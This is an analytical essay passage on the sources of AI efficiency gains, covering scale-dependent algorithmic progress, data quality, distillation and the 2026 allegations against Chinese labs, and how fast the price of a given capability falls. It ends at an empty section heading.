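Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones, including the way it encodes word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters during training. Most of the newer components had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including a switch to a new architecture, made small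 models 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The architecture mattered far more in larger models. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, can draw directly on every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They found that the part of the loss that training can remove was proportional to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for Transformers.

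The difference between those exponents means that the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger level.

Another improvement that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into more parameters. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, which led to the guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. Following the older advice wastes more and more compute as models get larger.

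Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the typical compute budget of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7×, and all the other innovations together give only 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain when measured in logarithms, so that the shares add up to 100%.

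The extrapolation is a weak point because the LSTM experiments stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the conclusion applies. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They also found little published work on how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. The two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain in these checks, so that finding is more secure than the estimate of the total gain.

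If the finding is right, rising efficiency in the usual estimates may not reflect new inventions. Developers' models would have looked more efficient every year compared with LSTMs even if they had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only trained larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who assumes that algorithmic progress will continue at its past rate may therefore also be assuming that compute will keep growing.

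Scale dependence also changes who benefits. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20×, less than the 32× from a decade of hardware improvement if performance doubled every two years. Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that everyone benefits equally from a gain in efficiency, but large developers would then benefit more. The companies behind the famous cost drops train at large scale, however. V3's training run was about 250 times as large as the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, so DeepSeek could use nearly every improvement that works at scale.

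### How much came from better data

The 2024 estimate does not separate better algorithms from better data. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers once trained on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material close to the tasks they want a model to perform. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

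Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran the best direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

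Together, the two savings came to 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well short of the 44× that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Filtering also has a limit, because most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. Their experiment did not cover text generated by other models or data that developers buy from experts.

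Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), doubts that data accounts for most of the efficiency gains. He studied a public contest in which programmers train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can. The contest holds the training text constant, so better data cannot explain the gains he found, which were about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding an estimate for better data raised the rate to about 2.2×. But part of that extra gain came from using data more sensibly. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a larger collection of no higher quality would have helped. Gundlach puts the gain from data quality alone at 2× to 4× over the whole period.

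Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, argues for an even lower rate of purely algorithmic progress. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have probably added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. As a plausible guess, Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8× from better data. Other splits would fit the total equally well.

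Byrnes also thinks that some higher estimates count the same gain twice. He suspects this of Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency was improving by about 4× a year, though Amodei did not explain how he reached that figure. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, drops to 40% after buying more chips because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then rewrites its software to get back to 60%. If the company records the last step as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts part of the growth twice. Commenters added that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that the experiments Byrnes relies on omit more than a dozen newer techniques used by DeepSeek and Moonshot.

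These small experiments consistently give about 1.6× a year, while studies of released models mostly give between 3× and 60×. Gains that depend on scale could explain part of the difference, as could post-training, which the small experiments omit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. A one-time gain of that size would raise the measured rate for only a year or two.

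The right explanation probably also depends on what a study measures. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper measured loss on fixed texts, which better training data improves only slightly, according to Byrnes. Gains that grow with scale are therefore the more likely explanation for that paper's results. The later estimates use benchmark scores, which developers can raise with data aimed at particular skills. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The recent cost drops are also based on benchmark comparisons, so better data and post-training probably explain more of them than new architectures do.

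### Catching up and moving ahead

In all these estimates, "progress" refers to two different things. Catch-up progress is the rate at which compute requirements fall for a capability level that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods let a developer with a given amount of compute go beyond what anyone has achieved. Scher's analysis measures catch-up progress, which researchers can observe by waiting for a model that matches the capability with less compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on a counterfactual, such as what a developer using 2023's methods would have achieved with 2026's compute.

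Catch-up progress can be much faster. A follower can skip much of the leader's search for what works and can tune its model to tests that already exist. It can also use distillation, which reduces the compute needed to match existing models but doesn't raise the limit of what anyone can build. The first model to reach a level also often uses more compute than necessary because its developer prioritized getting there early, which makes the later saving look larger.

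Scale dependence, however, favors frontier developers. Some methods help more at larger scales, so they could save a follower a little compute and a frontier developer a lot. Catch-up progress is therefore not faster by definition, though the advantages of following make it likely to be faster.

The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that capability among the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute had stayed fixed, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Better methods would then account for about half of the improvement, and larger training runs for most of the rest.

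A model that matches an earlier one with less compute is direct evidence only of catch-up progress. R1 showed that a developer could reach o1's level with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Suppose the whole tenfold reduction came from methods that OpenAI lacked and could use equally well at its own scale. With *k* at 0.168, ten times as much effective compute would add about 0.39 units of capability, or around eight months of frontier progress at the recent rate. The gain would be smaller if part of the reduction came from imitation or from methods OpenAI was already using privately.

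## How much of the saving comes from training on a stronger model's outputs?

Leading developers can often adopt a follower's better methods, but they can't copy savings from distillation, because they have no stronger model to learn from. The evidence suggests that distillation can cut the training compute needed to match most of an existing model's abilities by a factor of a few, and the compute needed to match it on narrow tests by much more. It is less certain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models of 2025 and 2026, and the people best placed to know have strong interests in the answer.

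### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%. In the strict form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce these probabilities. Training repeats four steps at each position in a text:

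1. The teacher reads the text so far and computes a probability *p* for every possible next token.
2. The student reads the same text and computes its own probabilities, *q*.
3. The training program measures the mismatch as *loss = −Σ p × log q*, summed over all the tokens in the vocabulary.
4. The program adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, but sets *p* to 1 for the token that comes next in the text and to 0 for every other token. A sentence of ordinary text shows the student only that Canberra was the next word, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Madrid. The student therefore gets more information from each token.

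A developer can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones. Customers of a closed model mostly receive only text, so they use a looser method, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as training on synthetic data. They collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them. Because the teacher draws its tokens according to its probabilities, the student can learn roughly the same thing as it would from the strict method, but it needs more text.

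The teacher's final answers are the simplest material to train on. Reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, are more valuable because the student can learn from them how to approach a problem. Providers of closed models often hide them for that reason. A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning.

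### Why imitation is cheaper than discovery

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find good solutions by trial and error. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training (10,400 steps of 512 answers each), many of them wrong, and DeepSeek allowed each answer to run to tens of thousands of tokens. To distill R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on only 800,000 examples that R1 had helped generate. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as separating the discovery of reasoning, which takes a massive amount of compute, from its application, which a student model can learn from examples.

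The second step is very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. A student with 32 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train on that many tokens once, by the six-operations rule. At 25% utilisation on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that takes about 850 chip-hours and costs about $1,700 at $2 an hour. Quoting $1,700 as the price of R1's abilities would be even more misleading than quoting $294,000, because it leaves out both the cost of developing R1 and the cost of pre-training the student.

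*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) fits equations that predict a student's performance from the compute spent on student and teacher. It finds that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if the teacher already exists or will serve many students. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student generally does better to train the student directly. The equations cover the strict form of distillation during pre-training, so they don't directly apply to fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

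### What the R1 students kept

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers, without reinforcement learning. The table compares the distilled models with R1, GPT-4o, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science with multiple-choice questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

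| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
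| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scores three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on science and programming. Mathematics scores alone would therefore overstate how well this model, which is small enough for a phone, compares with a leading closed model. The student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but less than half on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

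The 32-billion-parameter student did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model only matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The difference was larger for small models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, because its answers became repetitive as they grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 55.5% for the distilled student of that size. These are one company's experiments, and a better reinforcement learning recipe could narrow the gap.

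### From benchmark scores to compute saved

Epoch AI used the R1 students to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves. The students needed several times less compute than their GPQA scores would otherwise require, and multiple orders of magnitude less than their MATH scores would. The likely reason is that a small model can learn a procedure for solving equations from examples, but has less room to store facts about chemistry and biology.

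Part of the saving on MATH probably comes from reasoning at length, which a model can also learn without training on a stronger model's outputs. The model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 91.6% on MATH-500, less than three points below its distilled counterpart. Reasoning at length also moves some of the cost from training a model to running it. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens.

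The saving over many benchmarks is more useful to a follower trying to match a frontier model overall. Epoch AI found two pieces of evidence about it, one of which comes from Olmo 3, an open model from the American non-profit Ai2. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation in that case. A developer with a stronger teacher or a different recipe could save more.

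The other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Epoch AI thinks, based on how fast these models run, that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts.

Neither case measures training compute directly, since one uses token counts and the other uses parameter counts. Epoch AI concludes from this patchy evidence that distillation could let a developer approach the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a weak guess, but it fits DeepSeek's table, where the very large savings appear on tests of one narrow skill and shrink as the tests require more knowledge.

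### Where imitation stops working

One limit on the saving is how much smaller the student can be than its teacher. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad set of abilities. The strongest Qwen student needs almost as much computation as R1, since it uses 32 billion parameters for each token and R1 uses 37 billion. Running it mainly saves memory, because R1 has to store 671 billion parameters.

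A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Open models recap*, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect note that one of the best public collections of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, a very old model by the field's standards. Researchers have repeatedly tried stronger teachers, such as GLM-5.2, without clearly improving on it. Lambert, who used to build Olmo models at Ai2, isn't sure that fine-tuning one on Claude's reasoning traces would make it smarter. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a teacher can be too strong for its student, which they attribute to the gap in learning capacity between the two.

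The most important limit for recent models concerns agents, which carry out long tasks by writing code, running programs and reacting to the results. According to Lambert, developers use a stronger model's traces to give the student some initial competence in a new area, but most of the improvement then comes from large-scale reinforcement learning. This requires many hard tasks, simulated environments to attempt them in, and reliable ways to check success, most of which developers have to build themselves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes a frontier model's outputs as an excellent and fairly economical way to start a student reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

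The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued instead that distillation becomes more useful as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand object that this grading would be too slow and expensive. Lambert recalls that the American company Thinking Machines used roughly 20 to 40 million attempts in its final reinforcement learning run, and a developer would have to pay a rival's full price to have each one graded.

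That objection is convincing if the stronger model has to grade every attempt, but a developer could instead collect a modest number of grades and train its own grader on them. DeepSeek trained the model that judged R1's helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers, which V3 had judged. Whether anyone has done this successfully with grades from a closed American model is unknown, but the high cost of grading every attempt doesn't rule it out.

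### The accusations

American companies and officials made increasingly specific allegations during 2026. In February, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from its models, according to Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in attributing each campaign to a specific company. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the timing to the company's public plans.

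In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the memorandum also said that the resulting models cost a fraction as much but appear comparable only on select benchmarks.

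In July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. He published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether the recent Chinese models had learned from GPT systems.

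The most detailed government account is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 8 September. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy (quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). The table combines Anthropic's February counts with the agencies' allegations, as summarised in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

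| Company | Exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, February) | Alleged teachers and students (advisory, September) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and others |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude and Gemini models, for M2 |
| Alibaba | – | Claude and GPT-5, for Qwen |
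| StepFun | – | Claude and GPT-5 models, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | – | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for reasoning |

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its covert use on this scale. They describe the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness" but do not allege that Beijing directed them.

China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory in September as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

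In the 2025 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but it denied adding such text on purpose. It also repeated its reinforcement learning method on a Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, so that the model's original training data could not have included a reasoning model's traces. The model's AIME 2024 score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version. This supports DeepSeek's claim that the method works without training on a reasoning model's outputs, but it doesn't show what R1 itself was trained on.

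### What the volumes can explain

Anthropic and the agencies reported how much text the companies collected, but not how much it improved the resulting models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once on the American models' outputs and once on text from a weaker or open model. Brand doubts that anyone will publish such an experiment, because a developer would have to reveal how it obtained the data.

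Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. The total is 25 times the amount needed to distill R1, and Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If their exchanges were the same average length, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion.

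DeepSeek's detected use of Claude was therefore small. Its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 into the Qwen models. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers. Even if all of them had, 150,000 grades would be enough to train a grader like the one DeepSeek built for R1, but would cover less than 1% of the attempts in a run of the size Lambert mentions. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used models from three other developers.

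The agencies called V3's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". But most of the models they list as DeepSeek's teachers came out after the original V3 and R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, and the Gemini 2.5 models, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 followed later that year. These models could have contributed only to later updates. Of the models listed, only the GPT-4 variants could have helped to train the original versions, which became famous for their low cost.

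Adding the price of the data wouldn't change the $5.6 million much either. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, and 4 billion would cost $60,000. The large expense missing from the $5.6 million is the development of the teacher, which the teacher's owner has already paid for.

The timing also limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in the last weeks of post-training. That would be fast but possible, since Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Five weeks is too short for Fable to have shaped much of K3's pre-training.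 The agencies' longer list of teacher models for Moonshot includes older ones, which could have contributed earlier.

### Could Kimi K3 be mostly a copy?

Lambert thinks distillation from American models contributed little to K3, but agrees with Brand that Chinese developers use those models for fine-tuning data. Brand adds that a model learns its conversational style during fine-tuning, which is why some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. A model calling itself Claude is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that its stronger abilities were also copied. Lambert roughly estimates that training on a leading model's outputs saves a trailing developer a few months in one specific domain.

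Lambert also argues that if imitation were enough, every developer could now catch up easily by training on outputs from K3 or GLM-5.2. The one partial test so far comes from Thinking Machines, a well-funded company that had legal access to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used text from K2.5 to begin fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Interconnects rates Inkling as strong but not in the same class as K3, the model Moonshot built next.

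All the parties have something at stake. Lambert supports open-weight models and opposes legal restrictions on distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and argued in the same announcement that those companies' progress should not count as evidence against export controls on chips. The agencies published their advisory as part of a wider government effort against distillation.

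The evidence that large-scale copying took place is fairly strong, because Anthropic gave specific counts and observed one campaign from data collection to release. The claim that copying was the core of six companies' strategies is much less well supported. It would need evidence about the companies' other work, and the public record suggests otherwise for at least some of them. MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research compute outside final training runs, and Moonshot credits K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 to architecture, training methods and data. Of these three, only data could include much distillation.

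### The cost of following

A developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, avoids the cost of the stronger model's failed experiments as well as its final training run. DeepSeek tried two other ways of teaching a model to reason before settling on the one that produced R1. One rewarded each intermediate step, and the other searched through possible solutions as game-playing programs do, but neither worked well enough. Developers who trained on R1's outputs didn't have to run those experiments, so their low costs are weak evidence of what it will cost to create the next ability. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiments that distillation is economical and effective, but that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

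The saving also depends on continued access to a stronger model. Epoch AI points out that leading developers could keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback. The loss would hurt independent companies most, since large technology companies have more data of their own.

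Open-weight models are also becoming good enough to serve as teachers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this trend to continue and suggests that open models may be easier to learn from. A developer who has the teacher's weights can use the strict form of distillation, or have the student write its own answers and the teacher score every token. A follower cut off from closed frontier models would then still have a teacher, though a somewhat weaker one.

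Forecasts of frontier progress should give much less weight to the part of a cost drop that comes from distillation than to the rest. A tenfold saving that came entirely from methods the leader could adopt would be worth about eight months of frontier progress at the recent rate. If distillation supplied a factor of three, the remaining factor of 3.3 would be worth a little over four months. If it supplied a factor of six, the remainder would be worth less than two months. In all three cases, the next follower can still reach the old level with a tenth of the compute, provided it can also find a stronger model whose outputs it can train on.

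## How fast does the price of using a given capability fall?

Most of the 2026 releases drew attention for their prices, which were already falling fast. The main recent studies find that the lowest price for reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 every year. The average price customers pay has fallen much more slowly, because they have used most of the savings to move to better models. The price of using the best available model has tended to rise.

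### Building a price trend

To measure how fast the price falls, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a line to the prices. This is the direct method from the studies of training compute, with dollars in place of FLOP.

In 2025, Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, and these models set successive price records for matching it:

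| Model | Released | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price falls 40× a year according to the fitted line, or about 27× a year if only the first and last prices are compared. Nearly all of the drop happened in the first 14 months.

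Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Several rates were around 9×, including the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test, which is based on six models over 18 months. The fastest rate, 900× for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months. Over that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold. The 900× figure is an extrapolation of the trend line to a full year, and Epoch AI warned that the pace might not last.

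A price series that covers only the first few months after a model reaches a performance level is likely to show a faster decline than a longer series. In a newer Epoch AI analysis, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of a performance level falls at a rate of 75× a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors soon erode.

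### Why the estimates disagree

Roodman and Bye estimate that, overall, the price of using a given capability falls 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. Their estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and uses the cost per answer rather than per token. In their most dramatic example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

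Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2026) found a slower decline of 5× to 10× a year. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Among the models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, it fell 4.7× a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so the cost may not have fallen.

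They give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 range. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start later, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Results also vary with the choice of test. Cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one correct answer, is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues found that it fell 24.5× a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2× a year on AIME 2024. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning programming tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a fall of about 64× a year. Different standard ways of fitting the WeirdML trend give halving times from 1.67 to 2.37 months, or falls of 145× to 33× a year.

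All of these studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a score. Economists who build price indices usually want to measure the whole market, so they use a hedonic index, which fits one equation to the prices of many models and estimates how the price of a given quality changes over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices per token fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives more weight to the models customers use most, found a fall of 71% a year, a factor of 3.4, from February 2024 to October 2026. Over the same period, the average price customers paid fell only 17% a year.

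In both studies, almost all of the decline comes from new models, because companies seldom change the price of a model already on sale. OpenAI still listed o1 at $60 per million output tokens in September 2026, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), while the later o3 cost $8. As a result, prices fall in jumps. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half the total change in Zhu's index, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu's rate also depends on which benchmarks are used to measure quality. Leaving out six whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated rate considerably in some versions.

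*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports the slowest price declines. Du sorted models into three tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, with no clear trend among flagship models. But Du mostly defined the tiers by price, so a model that drops from $0.60 to $0.40 per million input tokens moves from the middle tier to the cheapest. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how fast any particular capability gets cheaper. The fits are also loose, explaining only 19% and 31% of the variation in the two lower tiers.

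| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5× to 10× |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | Token price at fixed quality, weighted by use | 3.4× |
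| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price at fixed quality, whole market | 1.7× |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | Token price within a price tier | 1.6× to 1.9× |

To predict when a specific ability will become cheap, forecasters should use the rates for the cheapest model at a fixed score, preferably those based on the price of a whole answer. These rates may still overstate how fast prices fall for broad abilities, because developers can train a small model to do well on one kind of test, and the cheapest model at a given score is often such a model. The market-wide indices are more useful for predicting what typical customers will pay.

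### How much of the fall is better technology?

To separate technical progress from business decisions, Gundlach and colleagues first looked only at open-weight models, since competition between hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics problems. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. If the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, hardware alone reduces the cost of inference by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, a year. Dividing by 1.43 gives annual factors of 3.2 for GPQA Diamond and 3.3 for the mathematics problems.

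This rate of about 3× a year includes gains from better data and distillation as well as better algorithms. It is similar to the older estimates for training compute, but it is not very precise, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8× for GPQA Diamond. It also applies only to models that set a new record for score or price. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2× a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers optimise for other things, such as speed.

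On the mathematics problems, prices for all models together fell 2.5 times as fast as prices for open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to shrinking profit margins on closed models. That is plausible, though closed developers may also have improved their technology faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues pointed out in an earlier analysis why the cause matters for forecasts: a company can cut its margin only until the price reaches the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer.

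### The price cuts of summer 2026

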